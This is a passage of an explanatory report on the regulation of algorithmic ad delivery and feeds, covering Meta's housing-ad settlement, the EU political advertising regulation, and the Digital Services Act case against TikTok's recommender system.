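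Another weakness of the design is that the two ads in a pair may have competed against different ads, unlike the pairs in the earlier audits. The researchers gave each ad a separate audience because two identical ads aimed at the same people would have competed with each other. They repeated each test on three audiences, so this difference is unlikely to explain a change in all 18 cases.

Ads under VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because both ads in a pair had the same budget, and $20 spread over 9.82% fewer people comes to about 11% more per person. Meta could have absorbed this cost but passed it on to advertisers, so a landlord with a fixed budget reaches fewer people with an ad for a flat.

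### Jobs, credit and college ads

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad without VRS, Black users received roughly 60 to 65% of the showings. Declaring it as a housing ad lowered that to 43 or 44%, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. Declaring it as a job or credit ad lowered it only to between 55 and 60%, leaving a variance of at least 13%.

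This comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence of how much VRS changes job ads in general. It also does not show that Meta broke a rule, because the settlement's targets apply only to housing. Meta has not published any targets for jobs or credit, so outsiders have no standard for judging the voluntary programme.

The scheme does not cover college ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law over how it delivers these ads. In 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* allowed the case to proceed.

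### Ways to meet the targets without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues also found three ways Meta could satisfy the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing.

One problem is that the formula counts showings instead of people. Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is half men and half women, and the platform shows the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each group has received half of the showings, so the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. The researchers recommend calculating variance from the number of different people reached. They do not say that Meta games the formula in this way, but they found that VRS lowers reach while meeting its targets, so the distinction matters in practice.

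The terms also give every ad the same weight, whether it has a thousand showings or a million. Since the race target for larger ads is 81%, up to 19% of them may exceed the threshold, and nothing prevents Meta from choosing the biggest. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using about 32,900 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion showings in total. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the showings, compared with about 19% for a random selection of the same size. Under the stricter threshold of 5%, 39% of ads may exceed it, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of the showings.

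These figures are hypothetical. Nobody has shown that Meta exempts large ads, and housing ads may be more uniform in size than political ones. The reviewer could have checked, because Meta's data included how many times each ad was shown. The researchers recommend that the reviewer do this, and that regulators set separate targets for large and small campaigns.

*Levelling down* means making an outcome more equal by reducing what the better-off group receives. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each, and the eligible ratios are equal. Its variance is 0.1. A platform could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to 200 fewer women and no more men, which would disadvantage those women without helping men who are looking for a flat.

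The researchers looked for this effect in the six pairs of hair product ads. In four pairs, both demographic groups saw less of the ad under VRS. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a corresponding rise for the other. Six pairs of ads for one product are too few to estimate how often levelling down happens, but they show that real ads can meet the settlement's standard this way. The researchers suggest requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total number of showings. That would rule out the cut of 200 showings in the example, but a platform could still comply by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people.

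An unrestricted delivery system buys the cheapest showings it can find, so any rule that makes it buy others will raise the price. Some loss of reach may therefore seem unavoidable, and the case against VRS is stronger if another method can balance an audience at a lower cost.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested a simple alternative to VRS, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Using the same six kinds of ad, they made another 36 comparisons between the combined results and those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

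Budget-splitting is also easier to explain. An advertiser or a judge can understand that each group received a quarter of the money, but no outsider can read the numerical summaries the VRS model uses to make its choices. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal showings, because some groups cost more to reach, so the researchers offer budget-splitting as evidence that better methods exist, not as a finished solution.

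A landlord could not split an ad budget by race, because most advertisers don't know the race of their audience and the settlement prohibits targeting housing ads by protected traits. Meta would have to split the budget for the landlord, as it already does for other purposes in its automated ad products. The researchers think Meta could estimate users' race as it does for VRS. But Meta proposed in the settlement to use those estimates only in totals, with protections against identifying individuals. To run a separate campaign for Black users, Meta would have to sort individuals by estimated race, which might require the parties to amend the agreement and would raise privacy objections.

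The researchers also suggest letting users turn off personalised delivery for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for other products. This would reduce the influence of predictions based on a person's past clicks, but it would help only those who found the setting and would not remove skew caused by competition from other advertisers.

### Whether supervision has ended

The settlement agreement ran for four years from the day the court approved it, and the judge kept jurisdiction only during that term. Both the agreement and the court's role were due to end by default on 27 June 2026.

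There appears to be no public confirmation from Meta or the government that supervision ended on that date, and no announcement of an extension. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's case page listed five reviewer reports, the last covering the summer of 2024. The agreement most likely expired on schedule, but the public evidence does not confirm this.

It is just as unclear whether VRS still runs. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page for special ad categories still covered housing ads on 5 September 2026, so advertisers still had to follow separate rules for them. This does not show that Meta still adjusts bids for housing ads, because Meta restricted the targeting of those ads for three years before VRS existed.

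If the agreement has expired, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or report to a reviewer. Meta's duty to keep the information it gave Guidehouse lasted only as long as the agreement, as did the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so the government could presumably bring a new case over later conduct, but it would need fresh evidence of how Meta delivers ads.

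Outsiders could collect some of that evidence by running the same ad twice, declaring only one copy as housing, and checking whether that copy's audience was more balanced by race. If the two audiences were equally skewed across several ads, that would probably mean that Meta had switched VRS off or relaxed it. The 2025 evaluation used 72 ads at $20 each for its main comparison, so repeating that comparison would cost about $1,440.

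## The EU law on political ad targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets rules for everyone who buys, sells or publishes political ads, whereas the 2022 settlement covered one company's housing ads in the United States. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Publishers must tell people why they are seeing a political ad, and the law limits the personal data anyone may use to choose the ad's audience.

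The law covers both the targeting and the delivery of political ads whenever they rely on personal data. Other rules govern the content of the ads. In the law's preamble, the EU explains that delivery algorithms are opaque and that their effect can differ from what the sponsor intended.

### Audits of political ad delivery

In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had already measured such a difference. They spent about $13,700 on political Facebook ads in the United States, using the paired-ad method to compare Democratic, Republican and neutral content. Registered Democrats made up over 65% of the audience for the Democratic ads, under 40% for the Republican ads and 47% for the neutral ones.

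The gap grew when the researchers used Facebook's own categories to target equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. Liberals then made up over 60% of the audience for Democratic ads and 25% for Republican ads. Prices differed too. The researchers ran an ad for Donald Trump, one for the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and a neutral ad, all aimed at conservatives:

| Ad | Conservatives reached | Price per 1,000 showings |
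|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

Among conservatives, the Sanders ad cost 40% more per showing than the Trump ad, and the pattern reversed among liberals. A campaign that tries to win over the other side therefore pays extra, and Facebook's reports to advertisers may not reveal the added cost.

Users' reactions could not fully explain the skew. In one test, the researchers ran ads that looked neutral to people but that Facebook's software treated as linking to a candidate's website. The skew and the price difference remained, so Facebook must have made part of the decision before anyone reacted to the ads.

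Ali and colleagues could measure only their own ads. The effect was strongest with small budgets, and it disappeared when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. They warned that limits on targeting could backfire, because when an advertiser targets a broader audience, the platform has more say in who sees the ad. This is the best argument for regulating delivery as well as targeting.

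In Germany's 2021 federal election, political ads on social media were shown more than 1.1 billion times. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, found considerable differences between the audiences that parties targeted and those their ads reached. They also found that the algorithm favoured populists, whose ads were shown more times for each euro spent.

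In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 25 EU countries. They analysed more than 110,000 ads from the three months before the 2024 European Parliament election, leaving out ads that explicitly targeted one gender. For each ad, they subtracted women's share of the audience from men's. This difference was 6.2 percentage points larger for populist parties' ads, after adjustments for content, age targeting, competition and country. Because men's share rises as women's falls, this means a male share about 3 points higher, roughly 57% instead of 54%, and not 6 points higher as the abstract states.

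The price advantage from 2021 is less clear in the 2024 data. Populist ads accounted for 25% of the spending but 21% of the showings, which is about 20% fewer showings per euro than other parties' ads. These totals mix countries with different ad prices, so they do not refute the German finding, but they are a reason not to generalise from it.

Neither European study can attribute a skew to the platform as firmly as a paired-ad audit can, because a party could have reached more men indirectly, for example by targeting an interest that mostly men share. But *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, a controlled test across several countries, also found large differences in the cost of reaching voters when content and budgets were identical.

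### The label and the transparency notice

Suppose the tram campaign from the earlier example takes place in an EU city, and Ana sees one of its ads. The ad must carry a label showing that it is political, who sponsored it and which referendum it concerns. The label must also show whether anyone used targeting or ad-delivery techniques, and link to a longer *transparency notice*.

The notice covers the money and the audience. It gives the amount spent on the ad, whether the funds came from public or private sources, and whether they came from inside or outside the EU. If the campaign or the platform used personal data to choose viewers, the notice must also include:

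- the groups of people targeted, and the criteria for including or excluding them
- the reasons for choosing those criteria
- the categories of personal data used
- whether an AI system targeted or delivered the ad, with "meaningful information" about its use
- the number of people who received the ad

Ana could learn from such a notice that the campaign chose residents aged 25 to 45 and that an AI system used her browsing history to select her. She would not learn that 70% of the ad's viewers were men, because the law does not require a breakdown of the actual audience by gender or political leaning. A platform could therefore publish a complete notice for every ad without revealing the skew that Ali and colleagues measured. *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms* similarly argues that current transparency tools focus on content and targeting and neglect delivery.

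Meta's voluntary archive, the Ad Library, was more useful in this respect because it included figures on how many men and women saw each ad, which allowed Bär and colleagues to study gender in 2024. The Commission could require such figures without a new law, since it may add items to the notice through a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months.

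After the 2024 European election, the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* and a group of researchers used public data on ad targeting to expose a questionable practice, as van Drunen recounts in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*. They found that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs, which let it avoid many voters of foreign descent without mentioning ethnicity.

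Van Drunen points out that nobody has a strong duty to check most of a notice's contents. Sponsors must supply truthful information. Publishers must ensure that a few items, such as spending and reach, are accurate, but they need only request corrections to the rest when something is obviously wrong. A false statement about why a campaign excluded certain people could easily go unnoticed.

### Consent and sensitive data

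Disclosure is only part of the law. An organisation may use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only if it meets three conditions:

1. It collected the data from the person concerned, so a campaign cannot use a list bought from a data broker.
2. The person gave explicit consent to this use, separately from any other consent.
3. It does not build profiles from sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions.

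Profiling based on sensitive data is banned even with consent. Platforms and campaigns also may not use the data of anyone they know, with reasonable certainty, to be at least a year below the voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers if they do not use personal data to select the recipients further.

The ban on sensitive profiling could rule out much of ordinary ad delivery. It also covers sensitive traits that a company infers from ordinary data, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026). If a model learns from Ana's clicks that she responds to ads from left-wing parties, it has arguably inferred her political opinions, and the platform could not use that prediction for a political ad even with her permission. Data protection authorities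 have not yet settled how broadly this reasoning applies. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, was still preparing guidelines in spring 2026.

The consent rule also affects who sees political ads. If a user refuses consent, the platform must offer them an equivalent service without political ads. If young people refuse more often than older people, campaigns will find them harder to reach. A platform doesn't need consent if it places ads without using personal data, for example beside articles about local transport.

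### Who is liable

The law divides responsibility among three roles. One organisation can hold more than one, for example when a platform both publishes an ad and uses personal data to deliver it.

| Role | Main duties | Supervisor | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, for whom the ad runs | Declare that the ad is political and supply accurate information | National authorities | 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover |
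| Publisher, such as a platform or newspaper | Add labels and notices, file online ads in a repository, handle complaints | National authorities | The same |
| Data controller, who decides why and how to use personal data | Follow the consent and profiling rules, explain the methods, publish the results of a yearly risk assessment | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

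The country where a company has its main EU base leads enforcement. For Meta and Google this is Ireland, which has split the work among its electoral commission, media regulator and data protection authority. Under the Irish rules, the extra penalty for a continuing infringement is at most €1,000 a day, too little to matter to a large platform. Bressanelli and Bernardi also note that the EU set maximum fines but no minimum, so companies could move to countries that punish breaches lightly.

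### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

Both companies left the market before most of these rules took effect. In November 2024 Google objected that the law defined political advertising too broadly. The definition includes ads from parties and candidates, and any other ad that is both likely and designed to influence a vote or a law. Google said this could cover ads on an extremely wide range of issues, which it could not reliably identify at scale. For example, whether an ad for an environmental charity counts could depend on its timing, audience and wording.

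Meta objected more to the limits on targeting and delivery. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) described an "impossible choice" between offering a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, and no longer selling the ads. Meta stopped delivering them on 6 October 2025. Its ban includes ads about social issues, so it affects charities and campaign groups as well as parties.

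Both companies have an interest in avoiding costly rules, and Bressanelli and Bernardi report doubts that a company like Google lacked the resources to identify such ads. But the profiling ban does conflict with the way Facebook's delivery system worked when Ali and colleagues studied it, so Meta's objection has some substance, although the law did not require either company to leave.

Politicians can still post on these platforms for free. A platform that carries an unpaid post is not providing a "political advertising service" under the law, so these rules on targeting and delivery do not apply to how its feed ranks the post. After the withdrawal, campaigns on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had to rely on unpaid distribution, which the law hardly regulates.

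### Political ads in Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 tested whether the companies could enforce their own bans. The research institute Political Capital and the fact-checking site Lakmusz monitored ads during the campaign. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), which ran 121 political ads promoting five AI-generated videos.

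Meta classified all 121 ads as political and removed ads one by one, but the page's operators published the same videos again as new ads. In 96% of cases, the replacement appeared on the day the old ad ended or the day after. At one point, 17 ads for a single video were running, and the campaign continued almost without a break for 50 days.

Meta usually acted quickly, taking less than a day on average and one to two hours on election day. But it treated each ad separately and apparently did not connect copies of the same video. Comparing new ads with removed ones would be simpler than judging whether each new ad is political. Google did worse, removing none of the 15 ads Political Capital reported, even though their content was much like the material Meta had removed.

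These cases do not show how the ads affected voters. Nor do they show what share of political ads escaped the bans, because the monitors were looking for violations. The problem extended beyond Hungary. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported in September that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing, and that Meta rejects such ads when alerted to them.

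### Lost archives and the European repository

When Google stopped selling political ads, it also removed seven years of EU political ads from its public archive, so researchers lost a record of who had paid for past campaigns. Meta's Ad Library still made the Hungarian investigation possible, but Alliance4Europe found important gaps. For instance, the library did not show when Meta had classified an ad as political, or whether Meta had removed an ad or its scheduled run had ended.

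The withdrawal has also made some kinds of research harder. For *The Cost of Reach*, researchers worked with three Dutch parties to place 135 identical ads and study how Meta's delivery algorithm priced them. The researchers could not repeat that test in the EU while Meta refuses political ads there.

The law provides for a European repository, a public archive of all online political ads in the EU. The largest platforms must make each ad and its notice available there from the moment of publication and keep them there for seven years after the ad last runs. Other online publishers have 72 hours to add an ad. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* reports that a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect. Publishers can choose whether to use the pilot, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository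 targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), and the Commission has not yet announced when the first full version will start.

Even a complete repository would contain little from Meta and Google while they refuse political ads. Bressanelli and Bernardi argue that the Commission should insist that it include any political ads that get past the companies' bans. That would preserve the ads, but an advertiser who hides an ad's political purpose to evade a ban is unlikely to supply honest information about its funding and targeting.

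### The German state elections

In September 2026 three German states, Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin, held elections without political ads on the main platforms. Two accounts of the campaigns differ on whether the lack of ads did harm.

In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, argues that lawmakers should have limited the law to transparency and checks on advertisers' identities. The group says the law's added rules on targeting drove the platforms out of political advertising and took away a tool that mainstream parties used far more than the far-right AfD did.

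In the three months before Germany's federal election of February 2025, parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms, which would be about €385,000 of that total. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD about five times as much each. Before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, a few hundred ads that mentioned parties got past Meta's ban, but they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns.

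In *Wahlen ohne Werbung* ("Elections without advertising"), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) attributes the loss of ads to a drastic reaction by the companies. Campaigners from several parties told Dachwitz that they had adapted by putting more money into events, cinema ads, regional newspapers and better online content. Martin Fuchs, an analyst of online campaigning, said there were 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election, and that new parties explained only part of the increase.

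Posters have one advantage over ads on a personalised platform, which is that people of all political views see them. A Green campaigner in Berlin pointed out that some people may never see the party's material online. But several campaigners missed being able to target ads by region, and some had used ads to reach people outside their own political bubble. In Ali and colleagues' audit, reaching such people cost more but was possible.

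The two accounts agree that feed algorithms now matter more and that they reward emotional or populist posts. They disagree about blame, partly because they differ on how to describe the same events, in which lawmakers set conditions and companies chose to leave. Whether the withdrawal helped the AfD is a factual question, and neither account provides enough evidence to answer it.

### Why the effect on votes is unknown

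The spending figures show that other parties lost more advertising than the AfD, but not that they lost votes as a result. Spending is also an imperfect measure of reach. If the AfD still got more showings per euro, as populists did in 2021, its share of the audience was larger than 2.75%. And the figures come from a federal election, while Who Targets Me's conclusion is about a state election.

Allcott and colleagues detected no effect in their 2020 US experiment but could not rule out a gain of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent. At that rate, the roughly €13.6 million that did not come from the AfD would have won about 400,000 votes, less than 1% of the nearly 50 million cast in Germany in 2025. Some of those votes would have moved between mainstream parties. This is a rough illustration and not a true upper limit, because German ads may work better than American ones, especially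 for little-known state candidates.

Comparing election results from before and after October 2025 could not isolate the effect of the withdrawal, because the parties' popularity, candidates and main issues also changed. No German state could serve as a comparison, because the companies had stopped selling political ads in all of them. Researchers could instead compare districts where mainstream parties had relied heavily on online ads with similar districts where they had not. If the withdrawal helped the AfD, the party should have gained more in the first group. Researchers would still have to account for the money that moved into posters and events.

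In Dachwitz's interviews, campaigners described their own work, and Dachwitz did not approach the AfD. Their replies are good evidence that parties found other ways to campaign, but they do not show whether those methods reached the same voters as the ads.

### The Commission's review

On 4 November 2026 the EU commissioner Michael McGrath hosted a meeting in Brussels with groups affected by the law. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists the meeting's aims as reviewing early experience, clarifying the law and making compliance easier.

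Bressanelli and Bernardi suggest reassessing whether the law should cover ads about issues, which would address Google's complaint about the definition. Who Targets Me would have preferred a law without the targeting rules, which would address Meta's complaint. If lawmakers also dropped the rules on delivery, a platform could again use its predictions about people's politics to decide which voters see a campaign's ads. Neither change would guarantee that the companies return, and Who Targets Me doubts that they would.

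## TikTok's For You feed under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's rules on political ads leave out unpaid posts, which fill most of a social media feed. The broader Digital Services Act (DSA) covers feeds as well. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. TikTok has about 170 million, according to *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026).

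TikTok's main screen, the "For You" feed, plays one short video after another. A recommender system chooses them, based largely on what the user has already watched and liked. The DSA requires TikTok to look for and reduce harms that this system may cause, without prescribing what the feed should show. It also gives regulators, auditors and researchers ways to check that TikTok does this. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) points out that earlier EU law dealt only with what a platform did once it learned of a particular illegal item.

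### Explanations and an off switch

Article 27 applies to every online platform except those run by small companies. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in its recommender system and why some count for more than others. The legal text, published by the Council of the EU, does not require numbers, so TikTok could presumably comply by stating that viewing time matters more than likes, without revealing how much more.

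Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. On TikTok, this version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so it avoids a weakness of X's chronological feed, which keeps showing people the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. But it helps only those who find the setting and are willing to give up a personalised feed.

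Neither article entitles Ana to know why a particular video reached her. People who post videos are entitled to an explanation, but only when a moderation rule is involved. If TikTok demotes Ben's video for breaking the rules, Article 17 requires it to give him reasons, but he gets no explanation if the video reaches nobody because a model predicts that viewers will skip it.

### Assessing and reducing risks

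Article 34 requires the largest platforms to carry out a *systemic risk assessment*, an analysis of the harms that may come from their service's design or use. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment covers four areas:

- the spread of illegal content
- fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
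- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being

For each area, a company has to consider the influence of its recommender and advertising systems as well as its content moderation. Skewed ad delivery falls under non-discrimination. Rijo reports that the first EU-wide summary of these risks, from November 2025, gave the example of job ads shown to people according to gender. For its search engine Bing, Microsoft had recorded a risk that biased ad targeting could affect protected groups' access to critical services.

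Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its suggestions include changing the service's design, testing and adapting recommender systems, limiting certain ads and marking deepfakes. The company chooses which measures to take, but has to consider how they affect users' rights, since removing too much content is also a harm.

The DSA sets no numerical target for any of this, so an EU regulator has to argue about whether a measure is effective. Meta's US settlement on housing ads did set targets, which let a reviewer calculate whether Meta had complied. But without fixed targets, the DSA can also cover harms that nobody had thought to measure when lawmakers wrote it.

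### Audits, ad archives and data for researchers

Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result. It can demand all relevant data and enter the company's premises, which is far more access than Guidehouse had when it reviewed Meta's housing ads. The auditor's opinion on compliance must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

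A negative audit opinion does not trigger a fine. The company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and describe any alternative steps. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish the report and the risk assessment, but it may remove confidential information from the public versions.

Article 39 requires an *ad repository*, a searchable public archive of every ad on the platform. The platform must keep each ad there until a year after it was last shown. Each entry lists the advertiser, whoever paid for the ad, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Like the transparency notice for political ads, an entry need not break down the actual audience by gender.

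Article 40 provides three kinds of access to platform data. Regulators can demand internal data and an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tests it. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. To get data that is not public, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. That regulator then orders the platform to provide the data, although the platform can propose a substitute if the order would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

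### The proceedings against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. By November 2026 it had issued five sets of preliminary findings:

| Date | Subject | What the Commission alleged | Outcome by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ad repository | The archive fell short of the law | Closed in December 2025 with binding commitments |
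| October 2025 | Researchers' data | Access to public data was inadequate | No final decision |
| February 2026 | Addictive design | TikTok neither assessed nor reduced the risk adequately | No final decision |
| July 2026 | Minors' accounts | Default settings exposed minors to strangers | No final decision |
| November 2026 | Rabbit holes | TikTok neither assessed nor reduced the risk adequately | No final decision |

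Preliminary findings are accusations, and TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any ruling. A board of national regulators also gives its view. The Commission may then issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, as IT-Online explains.

The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered the screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and doubted that parental controls work well when parents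 need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and planned to challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

The July findings are mainly about privacy, but one remedy concerns distribution. TikTok lets its feed recommend public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) calls on TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the feed. Teenagers could still post, and older ones could still choose a wider audience within TikTok, but the feed could not choose who sees their videos. TikTok told the Associated Press that it would review the findings and keep working constructively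 with the Commission.

### Two alleged failures over rabbit holes

In a *rabbit hole*, a feed responds to someone's interest in a topic by showing them more and more of it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, names sadness, isolation and body image as topics whose endless repetition can harm mental health. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules. Officials gave the example of "what I eat in a day" videos, which can look harmless one at a time.

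Removing individual videos would not prevent the alleged harm, because it comes from their sequence. The Commission makes two separate allegations about how TikTok handled this problem.

TikTok is alleged not to have properly assessed how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the company does discuss "concentrated content" in its 2025 risk report and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when every video follows the rules. But it gives one overall rating to a category that also includes spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others. It rates that category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after.

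A combined rating can hide changes in its parts. If people spent less time on TikTok but saw more repetitive videos, the rating might stay the same. Isola adds that the report provides little information about what the feed shows after someone watches a first video on a sensitive topic, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

The allegation about mitigation is that TikTok's safeguards do not work well enough. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on topics that may be harmful when repeated. The risk report does not specify how much repetition the models allow. A rule against showing two weight-loss videos in a row, for example, would still let them fill half the feed.

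TikTok supports its medium rating partly with figures on the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola also finds that these figures cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows.

The Commission also considers users' controls weak. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

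The feed could keep favoring a topic even after a user marks it "not interested". Suppose it scores each video by the number of seconds Ana is predicted to watch, and subtracts 10 if she has marked the topic "not interested". Her predicted watch time is 30 seconds for a weight-loss video and 12 for a cooking video. If she marks weight loss "not interested", the weight-loss video still scores higher, 20 to 12. Ana may watch such videos because they upset her, but the formula counts every second as a sign that she wants more.

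More deliberate signals have the same problem. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people may like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. In the example, the cooking video would then rank higher. But TikTok would have less information about people who never press a button, and many users probably like the accuracy that viewing time makes possible.

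TikTok rejects the findings, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distort how the platform works. It said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The most useful evidence for that claim would be a measurement of how much similar content people see before and after they use the controls.

### How strong the Commission's evidence is

According to Martin, Commission officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had studied some 20,000 videos with advice from mental health specialists and system-design experts. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm. This is plausible because the allegation concerns the feed's output. The X experiment similarly measured a feed's effects without access to the model behind it.

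The officials keep their specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Until a fuller account is public, outsiders cannot judge whether the 20,000 videos reflect what ordinary users see, though TikTok can challenge the evidence.

TikTok may have better data than anyone else on whether its safeguards work. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022. The review does not establish that the feed caused his death. Comparing such a control group with other users is the standard way to find out whether a safeguard reduces repetition, but Isola's account of the 2025 risk report mentions no such result.

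### Test accounts and donated data

Researchers without the Commission's powers have two main ways to study TikTok's feed. The browser extensions that recorded feeds on X are less useful because most people watch TikTok in a phone app.

One method uses automated test accounts. A researcher creates several accounts with the same stated age and location, and programs some to watch videos on one topic to the end and skip the rest. The others show no special interest in the topic. The researcher records every video each account receives and compares how many are on that topic. Since the accounts differ only in their behaviour, a large gap shows how the feed responds to that behaviour.

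Amnesty International (2023) used this method in *Driven into Darkness*, with partners that specialise in auditing algorithms. They ran dozens of automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, some of which rewatched videos about mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos that those accounts received were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts with no interest in the topic. When researchers operated accounts by hand and rewatched such videos, the share rose above half within 3 to 20 minutes.

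The tenfold gap is good evidence that the feed can produce a rabbit hole quickly, but it does not show how many teenagers end up in one. Real users have mixed interests, friends and moods, and few of them rewatch every sad video they see. A platform may also detect automated accounts and treat them differently. The audit also predates the period covered by TikTok's 2025 risk report, so the feed may have changed since.

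The other method is data donation. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and volunteers can pass their viewing histories on to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) uses histories donated by 347 users, which contained 9.2 million recommended videos, or about 26,500 per person. Users' daily viewing time rose the longer they had used TikTok, while their attention to the videos stayed about the same.

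Donated histories show what real people received over months or years, which test accounts cannot. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who are embarrassed or distressed by their viewing may be the least likely to share it. A history cannot separate the algorithm's influence from the user's. If Ana's feed fills with weight-loss videos after she starts a diet, the feed may have followed her interest or strengthened it, and her history would look much the same either way. It also omits the videos that TikTok considered but did not show her.

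The two methods work better together. Researchers can use donated histories to find realistic viewing habits, then program test accounts to follow them and change one habit at a time. Researchers would still need the access promised under Article 40 to see how TikTok's internal safeguards are set.

### What the tools have produced

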